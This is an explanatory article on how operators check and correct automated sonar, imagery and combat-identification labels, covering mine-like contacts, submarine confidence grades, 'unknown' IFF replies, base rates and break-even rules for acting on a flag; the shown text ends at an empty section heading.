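# How operators review and correct automated detections in time-critical surveillance

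## What a machine detection is and what the operator adds

Many surveillance systems now use software to search the output of a sonar, radar, camera or X-ray scanner, mark whatever stands out and assign it a category. A person then reviews the result before anyone acts. Navies work this way when they hunt mines and submarines, as do air-defence crews, missile-warning centres, analysts of aerial images and airport baggage screeners. The reviewer sometimes has hours, but often only minutes or seconds. Software can apply the same test to every image of a long survey, which no person can do. The reviewer may have information the software lacks, such as what the local seabed usually looks like or what a ship's captain intends to do with the answer.

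A *detection* is a machine's report that something in the sensor data stands out from the background. Once someone follows or examines the object behind the detection, that object is called a *contact*, though its nature may still be unknown. A *classifier* is software that assigns the detection a *label* from a fixed set of categories. The *operator* is whoever reviews the detection and accepts, changes or defers the label, whether their job title is sonar operator, hydrographer or analyst.

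### From echo to label

Suppose a metal cylinder half a metre high lies on a sandy seabed, and an underwater vehicle passes 40 metres to one side of it, 10 metres above the bottom. The vehicle's sidescan sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides in fan-shaped beams and records the echoes. The cylinder's echo arrives after about 55 thousandths of a second and is strong because the object is hard. The cylinder blocks sound from reaching the patch of sand behind it, so that patch returns no echo. As the vehicle moves on, successive pulses build up an image that shows the cylinder as a compact mark with an acoustic shadow behind it. The colours depend on the display. NOAA's *Side-Scan Sonar* describes images in which strong echoes are dark, while *How is sound used to find objects on the ocean bottom?*, a page on DOSITS, an educational site about underwater sound, shows a wreck with the colours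 reversed and the shadow black.

The shadow often carries more information than the echo, because its length depends on the object's height. By similar triangles, the half-metre cylinder casts a shadow about 2.1 metres long at a distance of 40 metres, but only about half a metre long at 10 metres.

Software then searches the image. Hydro International's *Automated Side-scan Data Analysis* describes an early prototype that the contractor SAIC built for charting surveys. Its steps are easier to follow than those of newer systems. The program looked for a peak followed by a shadow, scored each candidate roughly in proportion to the area of its face, and reported a detection wherever the score passed a threshold. It then measured 172 properties of each detection, such as shape and texture. A small neural network used thirty of these to sort the detections into real targets and clutter, so that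 a hydrographer would have fewer to review. Most recent research drops the hand-made measurements and trains a deep network on example images.

The operator usually receives a marked spot on the image, a label and a score. The label may be less definite than it seems. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual sequence in naval mine hunting as detection, classification, identification and disposal. Its classifier works at the second stage and sorts small patches of sidescan image into background, "mine-like contact" and "non-mine bottom object", none of which means "mine". When the task was only to separate mine-like contacts from everything else, the best versions found about 91% of the mine-like contacts in a test set of just 86 patches. With all three categories, the non-mine objects were the hardest to label correctly.

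The score is easy to misread as a probability. Turning it into one takes further information, above all how common real targets are. In *SCTD 3.0*, Zhang (2026) tested a current object detector on sonar images and found that a threshold of 0.182 gave the best balance between finding targets and avoiding false reports. Treating the scores as probabilities and discarding everything under 0.5 would have worsened that balance. Scores are still useful for ordering the work. Maritime Magazines' *The Future of Sonar Processing*, a supplier's account of its own software, describes confident detections rising to the top of the list while marginal ones get closer scrutiny.

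### Why sonar contacts are ambiguous

Sidescan is a form of active sonar, which means it emits sound and records the echoes. Frequencies of 50 to 100 kilohertz cover wide strips of seabed in coarse detail, while frequencies of 500 kilohertz and above give fine detail over a small area. According to NOAA, sidescan does not measure depth. The type of seabed also affects the image, because rock scatters sound and mud absorbs it.

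Zhang's dataset holds more than 10,000 images from synthetic aperture sonar, a relative of sidescan that combines many pulses along the track into a sharper picture. An object can look quite different from one image to the next and can resemble other kinds of object. Partial burial weakens the echo, uneven ground or a floating object can remove the shadow, and gravel produces clutter that overlaps with real targets. Zhang scored the detector on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the detector finds more objects with fewer false reports. At 240 kilohertz, it scored 0.900 on rings, helped by the distinctive hollow in their shadows. It scored 0.423 on spheres, because they have blurred shadows, sink easily into rippled sand and then resemble random bright points on the seabed.

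Metal objects that resonate when sound strikes them were easier to detect than others at 240 kilohertz but harder at 450, where the detector mistook 52% of the resonating cylinders for background. Zhang had only 39 examples of those cylinders, so limited training data may explain part of the drop. Operators can infer little about how well a classifier will work at one sonar setting from its record at another.

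The active sonar that warships use against submarines sends a pulse through the water and measures the echo instead of producing such a picture. The echo gives the object's direction, its delay gives the distance, and its pitch gives some sign of movement, rising if the object is approaching and falling if it is receding. DOSITS's *How is sound used to find submarines?* points out that a submarine's echo must still be distinguished from those of seabed features, whales and schools of fish. Pitch helps rule out the seabed, which does not move, but it is less useful for ruling out whales. Like the seabed, a submarine that lies still or crosses the beam at a right angle shows almost no change in pitch.

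Passive sonar listens for propellers, engines and pumps without giving away the listener's position, but a single bearing to a noise doesn't give its distance. The operator has to work that out from how the bearing changes over time, or from several listening points. Even the large American network of seabed hydrophones could locate a Soviet missile submarine only to within 93 kilometres or less, according to an early-1980s estimate that DOSITS cites. The War Zone's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See* describes operators who learn to recognise patterns by ear and by eye, and who piece a contact together from inconsistent scraps of data. In crowded waters, the number of contacts can quickly overwhelm them.

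Navies therefore combine the methods. Passive sonar can supply the first detection and a bearing, and active sonar can then help locate and track the object, according to *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025). The U.S. Navy no longer considers passive sonar adequate for finding the newest, quietest submarines. Software also processes the sonar data before it reaches the operator. *VOYANT Demonstrates Software-Defined Approach to Strengthen ASW Operations* (Naval News, September 2026), a press release from the British firm Voyant, describes tracking software that takes data from a Royal Navy sonar and feeds another company's AI decision aid. An operator using such a system reviews the output of two programs, and an error in the track can cause an error in the label.

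### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

A classifier that must say "target" or "clutter" can be right in two ways and wrong in two. It can label a real target as a target (a hit) or as clutter (a miss). It can label clutter as a target (a false alarm) or as clutter (a correct rejection). The SAIC prototype produced these counts for 24,726 detections from two surveys off New Jersey:

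| | Really a target | Really clutter |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled "target"** | 1,418 hits | 1,348 false alarms |
| **Labelled "clutter"** | 110 misses | 21,850 correct rejections |

The network detected 93% of the targets but also labelled 6% of the clutter as targets. Clutter outnumbered targets by about fifteen to one, so an operator reviewing the 2,766 detections labelled as targets would have found that nearly half were clutter.

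The counts also somewhat overstate the system's performance. "Really" here means in the judgement of hydrographers who had reviewed the same detections, which is weaker ground truth (independent evidence of what the object was) than a diver's inspection. The test set included 5,000 detections on which SAIC had trained the network. The table also omits objects that never passed the first stage's detection threshold, so the 110 misses are a minimum.

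Such counts depend on both sensitivity and criterion. *Sensitivity* is how well a person or machine separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they report a target. Psychologists measure it with d′ (d-prime), the distance between the typical evidence for targets and for non-targets, in units of the spread within each group. A d′ of zero means guessing. For the table above, d′ is about 3, assuming both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person or machine requires before reporting a target. Lowering it turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms, but does not change sensitivity. Engineers often speak of turning up a detector's "sensitivity" when they mean lowering its threshold, which in the terms used here is a change of criterion.

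The distinction matters for judging what an operator adds. An operator who rejected half of the 2,766 target labels at random would remove 674 false alarms on average, which might look like an improvement, but would also remove 709 real targets. An operator who recognises sand ripples and rejects the labels they caused removes false alarms while keeping the hits. Only the second operator has improved the separation of targets from clutter. There can also be good reasons to move the criterion, since a missed mine may sink a ship and a false alarm may take up a diver's morning, but that decision depends on the consequences of each error and takes no special skill at reading sonar.

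### A current review loop

Bedrock Ocean Exploration is a Californian company of just over 50 people. It sells vehicle time and survey data to navies and offshore energy firms (Burgess, *Bedrock Monitors the Ocean's Seabed Infrastructure*, 2026). In November 2026 it announced that its underwater vehicles now label contacts on board. The description of how this works comes from the company's own press release, which Seapower Magazine published as *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026).

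A Bedrock vehicle surveys in lines. At the end of each line, a deep-learning model searches the sidescan data for debris, infrastructure and possible unexploded ordnance, typically in less than a minute. When the vehicle surfaces, it sends the contacts ashore, each with its position and sonar image. The process typically takes under five minutes, whereas previously, recovering the data, processing it and picking contacts by hand could take days to months. The operators here are analysts ashore, who review the contacts because, according to Bridgit Boulahanis, the company's head of data, "a list of coordinates from an algorithm isn't a true contact". They can switch the model's marks on and off while they look at a contact, then accept it, reject it or add a note, depending on what the client needs to know. Their decisions also go into retraining the model.

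The option to hide the model's marks is sensible, because a box around a smudge encourages the analyst to see an object in it. With the box removed, the analyst can judge whether the smudge would have drawn attention on its own. Hiding the marks does not help with objects the model missed, however. *Advanced Autonomy for UUV Based SAS*, by Todd, Rodriguez Pinto and colleagues, describes an older practice in which an expert inspected every data sample after the mission. Recognition software narrows the search to its own detections, and an analyst who sees only those can correct false alarms but not misses. Bedrock's vehicles also send reports with snapshots from the sidescan sonar, the depth-measuring echosounder and the magnetometer, which registers iron. These give an analyst some chance of noticing a missed object, if there is time to look. The company attributes the model's accuracy to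 training on data from consistent sensors. That is a reason to expect good labels, but counts of the four outcomes would be better evidence.

### What the operator can do, and how fast

An operator has four options for a labelled contact. *Accepting* the label lets it stand, along with any action it triggers. *Overriding* it means replacing it with another label, which can be the opposite label or a less specific one. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013), on sonar contacts at sea, lists levels from "submarine" through the vessel's type, nationality and class to one named boat. An operator who doubts that a contact belongs to a particular class may still be confident that it is a submarine, and can report that.

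To *defer* is to withhold judgement until more evidence arrives. For the cylinder on the sand, that evidence could be a second pass from another direction, which changes the echo and the shadow, or a magnetometer reading to tell steel from rock. Even experienced operators sometimes spend hours on sonar images and need views from several angles, according to a supplier's account in Hydro International's *Object recognition for side-scan sonar and video feeds*. To *escalate* is to pass the decision to someone with more experience, information or authority. On a submarine that is usually the sonar supervisor, who stands behind the operators, sees all their displays and looks for what they have missed. Bedrock's three choices cover accepting and overriding, and an annotation could record a doubt, but somebody must then act on it.

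How many of these options the operator can use depends on the time available. Work is time-critical when a correct answer loses its value after a deadline the operator does not control. An air-defence crew with a missile coming in may have seconds, too few to check a second sensor or talk to a superior, so deferring amounts to deciding not to fire. A baggage screener also has seconds per bag, but can easily send a doubtful one to a hand search. Missile-warning staff have minutes, but the people they must consult need some of that time.

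In mine clearance, an operator may have hours to review a single contact, and the whole operation can last far longer. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that American forces began preparing to clear the mines on 11 April 2026, used divers and underwater drones, and announced in late August that the shipping lanes were clear. At that pace operators can defer decisions, though each unresolved contact keeps a stretch of water closed. A Bedrock analyst's deadline is the vehicle's departure, because a second look after that requires another trip instead of one more survey line.

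## Checking that the label answers the operational question

Suppose a sonar classifier labels a length of old drainpipe on the sand "mine-like". The label is correct, because the pipe has the size, shape and shadow of a mine in the sonar image. But the harbour master wants to know whether a tanker can safely pass, and the operator can't answer that by accepting the label or by overriding a correct one.

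The *operational question* is what the user must know in order to act. Whoever assembled a classifier's training data chose its categories, often for another purpose, so they may not answer this question. Even an accurate label can therefore be inadequate. Combat identification is the work of telling friends, enemies and neutrals apart. Its usual military definition, as quoted by AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, requires the description of an object to be both accurate and "sufficient to support engagement decisions".

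### A check in three steps

The operator first writes down the question in the words of the person who will act on the answer, including the action and the deadline. An example is "Can a loaded tanker use the northern channel at six tomorrow morning?" A question like "What is this?" is too vague.

The next step is to list the classifier's categories and, beside each, the things it covers. In the sidescan classifier that Kwon and colleagues built, "mine-like" could include a live mine, but also a practice mine, an oil drum and a drainpipe, which the tanker can be allowed to sail over.

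The operator then names the missing fact that would determine whether the ship may sail. For the cylinder, that fact is whether the object is a live mine. Naming it helps the operator choose what to do next. Another sonar pass would give a better estimate of the cylinder's length, but a pipe and a mine can be equally long, so a camera or a diver is more likely to settle the matter. An operator who defers "for more evidence" without saying which evidence can spend an hour collecting data that doesn't help decide whether the ship may sail.

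A label may be good enough for one user and not for another. In the Bedrock press release that Seapower Magazine carried, the company's head of data says the question in mine clearance is whether an object could be explosive. An engineer planning a cable across the same seabed may only need to know that an object half a metre high lies there, because the cable will go around it whatever it is. The detection would then be enough, and the operator would not need to spend time labelling the object.

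The question also varies within mine clearance. American doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016), requires the commander of a clearance operation to choose one of five objectives. Each implies a different question, and a "mine-like" label leaves something different open:

| Objective | Question | What "mine-like" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
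| Exploratory | Are there any mines here? | Whether at least one contact is a mine |
| Reconnaissance | How far does the minefield extend, and what is in it? | The types of mine, and which contacts near the edge are mines |
| Breakthrough | Can ships get through in the time available? | Whether contacts in the channel are mines, if ships cannot steer around them |
| Attrition | Is the threat to continuing traffic as low as possible? | Whether someone has laid more mines since the last pass |
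| Clearing | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Which contacts are mines, and how many mines the sonar missed |

In exploratory operations, the operator has to find out whether an area contains any mines. One confirmed mine is enough to answer yes, so it makes sense to inspect the most suspicious contacts first, but identifying a hundred contacts as drainpipes does not rule out mines elsewhere in the area. In a breakthrough, the operator may not have to identify anything, provided the ships can keep clear of every mine-like contact. The doctrine also lets a commander send shipping around the whole field if the field does not block an important route, and then most of the contacts can stay unidentified.

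An air-defence crew with seconds to act has no time to write down criteria for a decision, so someone has to write them before the watch begins. American forces already do this for decisions to fire. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Supplement to the DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2011) defines *positive identification* by criteria in the rules of engagement, which a potential target must meet before anyone attacks it. Commanders set these criteria before combat, and the criteria can differ between operations. Two crews in different operations could therefore see the same track with the same label and rightly reach different decisions.

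### From "mine-like" to "mine"

Mine-clearance crews distinguish classification from identification. Classification sorts a contact as mine-like or not, mostly by its size, shape and shadow. Identification determines whether it is a mine and, if possible, which type. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mine Neutralization* lists avoidance and, when necessary, neutralization after identification.

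Each step up needs different evidence. To go from a detection to a mine-like contact, the operator looks for dimensions that match known mines, a shadow that fits the echo, and an outline that holds its shape when scanned from another side. Sand ripples and gravel patches tend to fail this last test. To go from mine-like to mine, the operator needs a feature that a drum or pipe would not have, such as a sensor housing, a lifting lug or a maker's marking. Sonar rarely shows such detail, so identification usually falls to a camera on a remotely operated vehicle or to a diver.

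Harmless objects that look like mines are common enough to have their own name, "non-mine, mine-like bottom objects". The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, link them to areas where the seafloor is rough. Because of these objects, a quoted accuracy means little unless the reader knows whether the test was to find mine-like contacts or mines. The classifier that flagged the drainpipe was correct on the first test but raised a false alarm on the second. The detection rate that Kwon and colleagues reported is for mine-like contacts, so it does not show how many of them would have turned out to be mines.

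Old surveys can sometimes make a dive unnecessary. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the U.S. Navy surveys planned shipping routes in peacetime and catalogues the contacts on them, so that in a war it can tell whether anyone has laid mines and can clear the route faster. A contact that was already there three years ago is less likely to be a new mine, while one that has appeared on previously bare sand should be checked first. But the comparison can't identify a contact, because a storm can uncover an old drum and an enemy can lay a mine beside a known wreck.

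Identifying every contact would still not prove that the channel was safe, because the sonar may have missed some mines. The doctrine's clearing objective is to remove as many mines as possible until the risk to friendly shipping is acceptable, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The operator can report how many contacts are unresolved and where in the channel the sonar worked poorly, which is more useful for that decision than the word "clear".

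The word "classification" can cause misunderstandings between people from different fields. To a software engineer, it means assigning any input to any category. In mine clearance, it does not include deciding that the object is a mine. In submarine hunting, it can include deciding whether the submarine is friendly. An operator who hears that a contact "has been classified" should ask what category it received and on what evidence.

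### How certain is the submarine?

Submarine hunters can seldom send a diver to look at a contact, so they grade their confidence that it is a submarine. Every grade records the strength of the evidence for that same claim, whereas each step in mine clearance addresses a new question about the object.

The lowest positive grade is *possible submarine* (POSSUB), which *Tactics 101*, a guide on a hobby wargaming site, describes as the older term for the report that follows a first detection. A possible submarine has some evidence in its favour but too little for a higher grade, and crews often add whether their confidence is high or low. The next grade, *probable submarine* (PROBSUB), requires strong evidence from several characteristics that support one another. For the highest grade, *certain submarine* (CERTSUB), someone has normally seen the contact and recognised it as a submarine, so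 good echoes alone justify "probable" at most. *Non-submarine* covers contacts that the crew has ruled out. These usual meanings are well known, although navies keep many of their detailed criteria in restricted manuals.

A search in February 1948 shows how several observations can together suggest that a sonar contact is a submarine. The American escort ship *Raby* was with a task force preparing nuclear tests in the Pacific when it held a contact that gave good echoes and characteristic traces on the recorder. The pitch of the echoes changed fairly consistently, which was evidence against the seabed as the source, and the crew heard propeller noise, which was evidence against a whale. They lost the contact whenever they came within 400 to 500 yards, as would be expected if it was a submarine deep enough for the sonar beam to pass over it.

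There was also evidence against a submarine. The water was clear and visibility good, but nobody saw a periscope or a hull. The contact did not reply to a sonar challenge, and it drifted north-west at only about one knot overall. The Americans judged that it was a deeply submerged submarine and graded it "probable". They searched until seven in the morning on 21 February and found nothing to justify a higher grade.

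Even if they had seen it and raised the grade to "certain", they would not have known whose submarine it was. The category is too coarse for a decision to attack, however confident the crew is in it. Orders for a later test series addressed this gap. Under Plan No. 1-53 of Task Group 7.3, which guarded the test area, a ship that found an unidentified submarine taking no hostile action was to report the contact. It was also to signal to the submarine by flashing light and flag hoist, which gave the submarine a chance to identify itself.

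A crew can usually identify a friendly aircraft faster than a friendly submarine. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio system that queries an aircraft's transponder, and a valid reply marks the aircraft as friendly. Radio of this kind does not work under water. COE CSW's *Identification of Friendly Submarines*, from a NATO-accredited centre for operations in confined and shallow waters, describes software that performs a similar exchange through underwater communication devices. When the centre wrote, NATO had no common standard for this. Where neither side has such equipment, a crew must rely on the sound of the submarine and on knowing where friendly submarines are supposed to be. The finer classification levels in *A Target Classification Decision Aid* help here because a crew that recognises a submarine's class can often infer which navy it belongs to.

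### When the right category is missing

Some objects belong in none of the classifier's categories. Many classifiers scale their scores to add up to one across their categories, so they assign even an unfamiliar object to one of those categories, sometimes with a high score. For such an object, a high score means only that it resembles that category more than the others.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes four basic problems in combining evidence: imprecise evidence, doubt about which object the evidence belongs to, conflicting sources, and ignorance of the possible identities. It addresses the last with an *open-world assumption*, which means that the true identity may be missing from the list of candidates.

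A small example shows what the assumption changes. A crew is considering only two identities for a contact, submarine and whale. A passive sonar picks up machinery, and its software puts a weight of 0.8 on "submarine" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. An active sonar finds that the contact is small, and its software puts 0.7 on "whale" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Multiplying the weights gives four results:

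- submarine: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- whale: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- still undecided: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- contradiction: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

A method that assumes the list is complete discards the 0.56 assigned to the contradiction and rescales the rest to add up to one. This raises "submarine" to 0.55, which looks like modest support. The transferable belief model can keep the 0.56 as weight on "none of these". That weight is a useful warning, because an object with an engine and the size of a whale may well be an underwater drone. The contradiction could also mean that the two sonars picked up different objects, or that one of them was wrong. In all three cases, the operator should be slow to accept "submarine".

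Most displays do not show such a figure, but an operator can apply the same idea by asking what the classifier would do with an object it had never seen. If it would pick the nearest category, the operator should check whether anything about the contact fits that category badly. If something does, the operator can legitimately override the label with "none of the available categories", provided the software accepts that entry.

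### When the label is true but intent is unknown

The label "vehicle" is correct for both a fighter's truck and a farm worker's van. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, an American attack hit a vehicle carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

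*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, connects the strike with Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme that uses software to find objects in drone footage and other imagery. During the raid, most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The Intercept published the same account on the same day, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, so the two articles do not corroborate each other.

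Some parts of this story are better supported than others. The description of the men's evening and the attack comes from Barakat's interview with the American broadcaster NPR. The U.S. military rejected his claim of harm, then opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The vehicle Maven detected was probably the one carrying Barakat, but this is inferred from the order of events. The claim that the detection persuaded the commander to attack is a further inference. Shabibi reports that the attack followed the detection, but not what label the software displayed or what else the commander knew.

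If the account is right, Maven may have correctly identified the vehicle at Barisha. The commander had to decide whether the people in it threatened the raid, which depended on who they were and what they were doing, and no object label could settle that. Longer observation might have shown whether the vehicle was approaching the compound or merely using the road past it, and earlier footage might have shown where it came from, but there may be little time for either during a raid. A commander who fires without that information is acting on the vehicle's location and timing, and a review should examine that reasoning separately from the software's accuracy.

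A detection may also make an ordinary object seem more suspicious than it is. On this account, the vehicle might have gone unnoticed without Maven. Someone expecting an attack can easily mistake the discovery of a vehicle near a raid for evidence of hostile intent.

### When the label is out of date

A label that was correct when the software assigned it can be wrong by the time someone acts on it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested this with 24 participants. Blue-force tracking shows friendly troops on a map, using positions they transmit. When the positions were ten seconds old, participants treated friends as enemies more often. Telling them about the delay did not remove the problem.

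A soldier running at three metres a second covers thirty metres in ten seconds, so a map with data that old shows a friend where there is none and no friend where the soldier now is. While deciding whether to shoot, the participant would also have had to imagine where each soldier on the map might have moved. A note that the data are old still leaves the operator to make this correction.

Submarine hunters face the same problem over longer periods. When they lose a contact, they mark a *datum*, which the U.S. Navy defines as the last known position of a submarine or suspected submarine. They do not move the mark to correct for drift. After one hour, a submarine making five knots could be anywhere within five nautical miles of the datum, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. After two hours, the area is four times as large. The grade "probable submarine" may be as well founded as it was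 at the start, but a helicopter crew can no longer use it to decide where to drop a buoy.

Most objects on the seabed stay put, but the label "no mines" still goes out of date. A survey on Monday cannot rule out a mine laid on Tuesday. The operator should therefore check when the sensor data was collected as well as when the report was issued, since processing may have added hours or days between the two. If the question is about tomorrow morning, the operator may also need to know what has happened since the survey.

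### What "unknown" means

Systems that query a target to find out whether it is friendly produce a label that is especially easy to misread. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, from the American military's news service DVIDS, describes a trial of devices that soldiers align with a weapon and point at the target. A reply identifies the target as friendly, and without one the device reports "unknown". The trial was a response to the 1991 Gulf War, in which ground forces firing at other ground forces caused 61% of friendly-fire incidents.

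An enemy will not reply to an identification query, and neither will a civilian, who carries no transponder. A friend will also fail to reply if the transponder is broken or switched off, or if a wall blocks the signal. Friendly aircraft can also go unidentified. In 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg*'s systems tagged American jets "unknown". The operator learns only that no reply was received, and how strongly that suggests an enemy depends on who else in the area would also have failed to reply.

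In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 participants played a soldier in a simulation and decided whether to shoot at figures that appeared. They did this sometimes unaided and sometimes with a rifle-mounted device that signalled "friend" or "unknown". The "friend" signal was reliable. Figures marked "unknown" were enemies 67% of the time in one condition and 80% in another, and the researchers told only half the participants these percentages.

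The researchers measured reliance by how far the device shifted each participant's criterion for shooting. Someone who knows that "unknown" means an enemy four times out of five can reasonably shoot on less additional evidence than someone who knows it means an enemy two times out of three. Informed participants made this adjustment better than uninformed ones. Participants who believed the device was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief in its reliability did not correlate with reliance.

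The percentage also depends on the setting. If there were 40 enemies and 40 friends, and ten of the friends' transponders were out of order, the device would report "unknown" for 50 people, 80% of them enemies. With 50 civilians added, it would report "unknown" for 100 people, 40% of them enemies, even though it was working exactly as before. A soldier who had learned the 80% figure in training would now be wrong more often than right in treating "unknown" as "hostile".

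In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared four displays that showed the reliability of a target-identification device, so that users would not have to remember it. Each display used a pie chart or a random mesh of coloured patches, and showed reliability either together with the target's identity or separately. In the first experiment, participants engaged targets in a simulation. They relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined reliability with identity, and they told friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used brief views of still scenes, the mesh was better only at lower levels of reliability. These displays depend on an accurate reliability figure, which somebody has to update when civilians enter the area.

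Soldiers in live-fire conditions have the same trouble when the device fails. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment in which twelve American military police fired live rounds while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their identification device worked either every time or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the device's reliability significantly affected friendly fire. Neither significantly affected how many enemy targets the soldiers missed, though a modest effect could have gone undetected with only twelve soldiers.

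Treating every "unknown" as harmless would be a mistake too. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* describes the possible consequences of each error. Misidentified civilians may die, and their deaths may turn a population against the force. Enemies whom soldiers mistake for friends can move freely. Waiting to identify people or vehicles with enough confidence may also force an operation to pause.

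The operator can make an "unknown" label more useful by reporting why the contact might not have replied. After reading "No reply to two queries, line of sight clear, friendly patrol due on this road", the commander knows to radio the patrol. If the report is "No reply, no friendly forces within ten kilometres, civilian traffic normal", the contact is unlikely to be friendly, but further queries won't show whether it is a civilian or an enemy.

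## Working out how likely the label is to be right

Suppose a survey of a harbour approach finds 2,000 objects on the seabed, 20 of which are mines. A classifier flags 90% of the mines and 5% of the other objects. It therefore flags 18 mines and 99 other objects, so a flagged object has about a 15% chance of being a mine. This probability is easy to confuse with the 90% detection rate.

The classifier flags 18 of the 20 mines, or 90%, and 99 of the 1,980 harmless objects, or 5%. The operator therefore receives 117 flags, and 18 of them, or 15%, are on mines. This share is the *positive predictive value*. A supplier can measure the 90% in trials before delivering the classifier, but the predictive value also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all contacts that are targets, which varies from one stretch of seabed to the next.

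### How the base rate changes the answer

The table applies the same classifier to 2,000 objects at four base rates. Fractions are averages over many such surveys.

| Base rate | Mines | True flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 2% |
| 1% | 20 | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| 10% | 200 | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 95% |

Researchers often test classifiers at base rates much higher than an operator will meet, because a network needs many targets to learn from. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, thinned out or duplicated the clutter in their sonar images until there were about seven targets to every thirty pieces of clutter. A larger set, which they used to monitor training, had one target to every 159 pieces of clutter. A classifier that flags 90% of targets and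 5% of clutter would have a predictive value of 81% on the adjusted images and 10% on the larger set.

Operators seldom know the base rate, but they can usually estimate a range for it from earlier surveys and reports of minelaying. If it is between 1% and 10%, a flag is between 15% and 67% likely to be right. This range is wide, but it may be narrow enough if the operator would do the same thing at both ends.

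Operators can do the calculation quickly at a console if they use odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that an object is a mine are 20 to 1,980, or 1 to 99. The classifier flags 90% of mines and 5% of harmless objects, so a flag is 18 times as common on mines and multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99. This multiplier is the *likelihood ratio*, and any independent piece of evidence has one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

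The absence of a flag is also evidence. Two of the 1,883 objects that the classifier leaves unflagged are mines, so the chance that an unflagged object is a mine falls from 1% to about 0.1%. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes the same reasoning. In August 2009 a French research vessel towed a sonar over part of the area where the airliner might have sunk, and found no wreckage. The analysts assumed that the sonar had a 90% chance of detecting a debris field, so they cut the probability of every location in the searched rectangle to a tenth of its previous value, relative to the locations outside it. The 90% was a subjective estimate, though the sonar had picked up things as small as oil drums. If the analysts had treated the rectangle as empty, they would have had no reason to search it again.

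### What an operator's review changes

In this example, an operator then examines only the 117 flags, keeping 85% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

| | Mines | Harmless objects | Share that are mines | Share of all mines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 18 | 99 | 15% | 90% |
| Kept by the operator | 15.3 | 9.9 | 61% | 76.5% |

The review removes nine in ten false alarms and makes a remaining flag four times as likely to be right. But the operator also rejects 2.7 real mines on average and never sees the two that the classifier missed. Even if the operator kept every true flag, only 90% of the mines would be found.

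The 61% figure is based on the assumption that the operator's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, so that the operator is no more likely to mistake a harmless object for a mine when the classifier has already done so. This is optimistic, because the 99 false flags are the most mine-like 5% of the clutter, while the operator's error rate may come from a training exercise on ordinary seabed. If the operator lets through 30% of these harder objects instead of 10%, 29.7 false alarms remain and the predictive value falls to 34%. An operator's error rate used in this calculation should therefore be measured on objects the classifier has flagged.

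### When to act on a flag

A flag with a 15% chance of being right may still justify sending a diver. Suppose each miss causes a loss of *M* and each false alarm a loss of *F*. Ignoring all 117 flags would miss 18 mines, for a total loss of 18*M*, while treating them all as mines would produce 99 false alarms, for a total loss of 99*F*. Treating them all as mines is therefore better whenever *M* is more than 5.5 times *F*.

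At any probability, the rule is to act if the loss from a miss, divided by the loss from a false alarm, is greater than the chance that the object is harmless divided by the chance that it is a mine. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a fuller version, which subtracts from the loss for each error the loss that the correct decision would have caused. This matters if, for example, removing a real mine is expensive. If a false alarm is worse than a miss, as it may be for a crew deciding whether to fire at an aircraft that could be an airliner, the rule is to act only when the probability that the threat is real is above 50%.

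After the operator's review, the 2,000 objects fall into three groups with very different break-even points:

- Flagged, and kept by the operator (15.3 mines, 9.9 harmless): act if a miss costs more than 0.65 times a false alarm.
- Flagged, but rejected by the operator (2.7 mines, 89.1 harmless): act if it costs more than 33 times.
- Never flagged (2 mines, 1,881 harmless): act if it costs more than 940 times.

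Suppose a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. The contacts the operator rejected are then still worth treating as mines. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, acting on every flag causes 199 units: 100 from the two missed mines and 99 from the false alarms. Although the review quadruples the predictive value, acting only on the flags the operator kept raises the total to 245, because the operator discarded 2.7 mines to avoid 89 false alarms.

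The operator is still useful here. This operator keeps 85% of mines and 10% of clutter, which means they distinguish the two reasonably well (d′ = 2.3), but they demand too much evidence before keeping a flag.

### Requiring less evidence after an alarm

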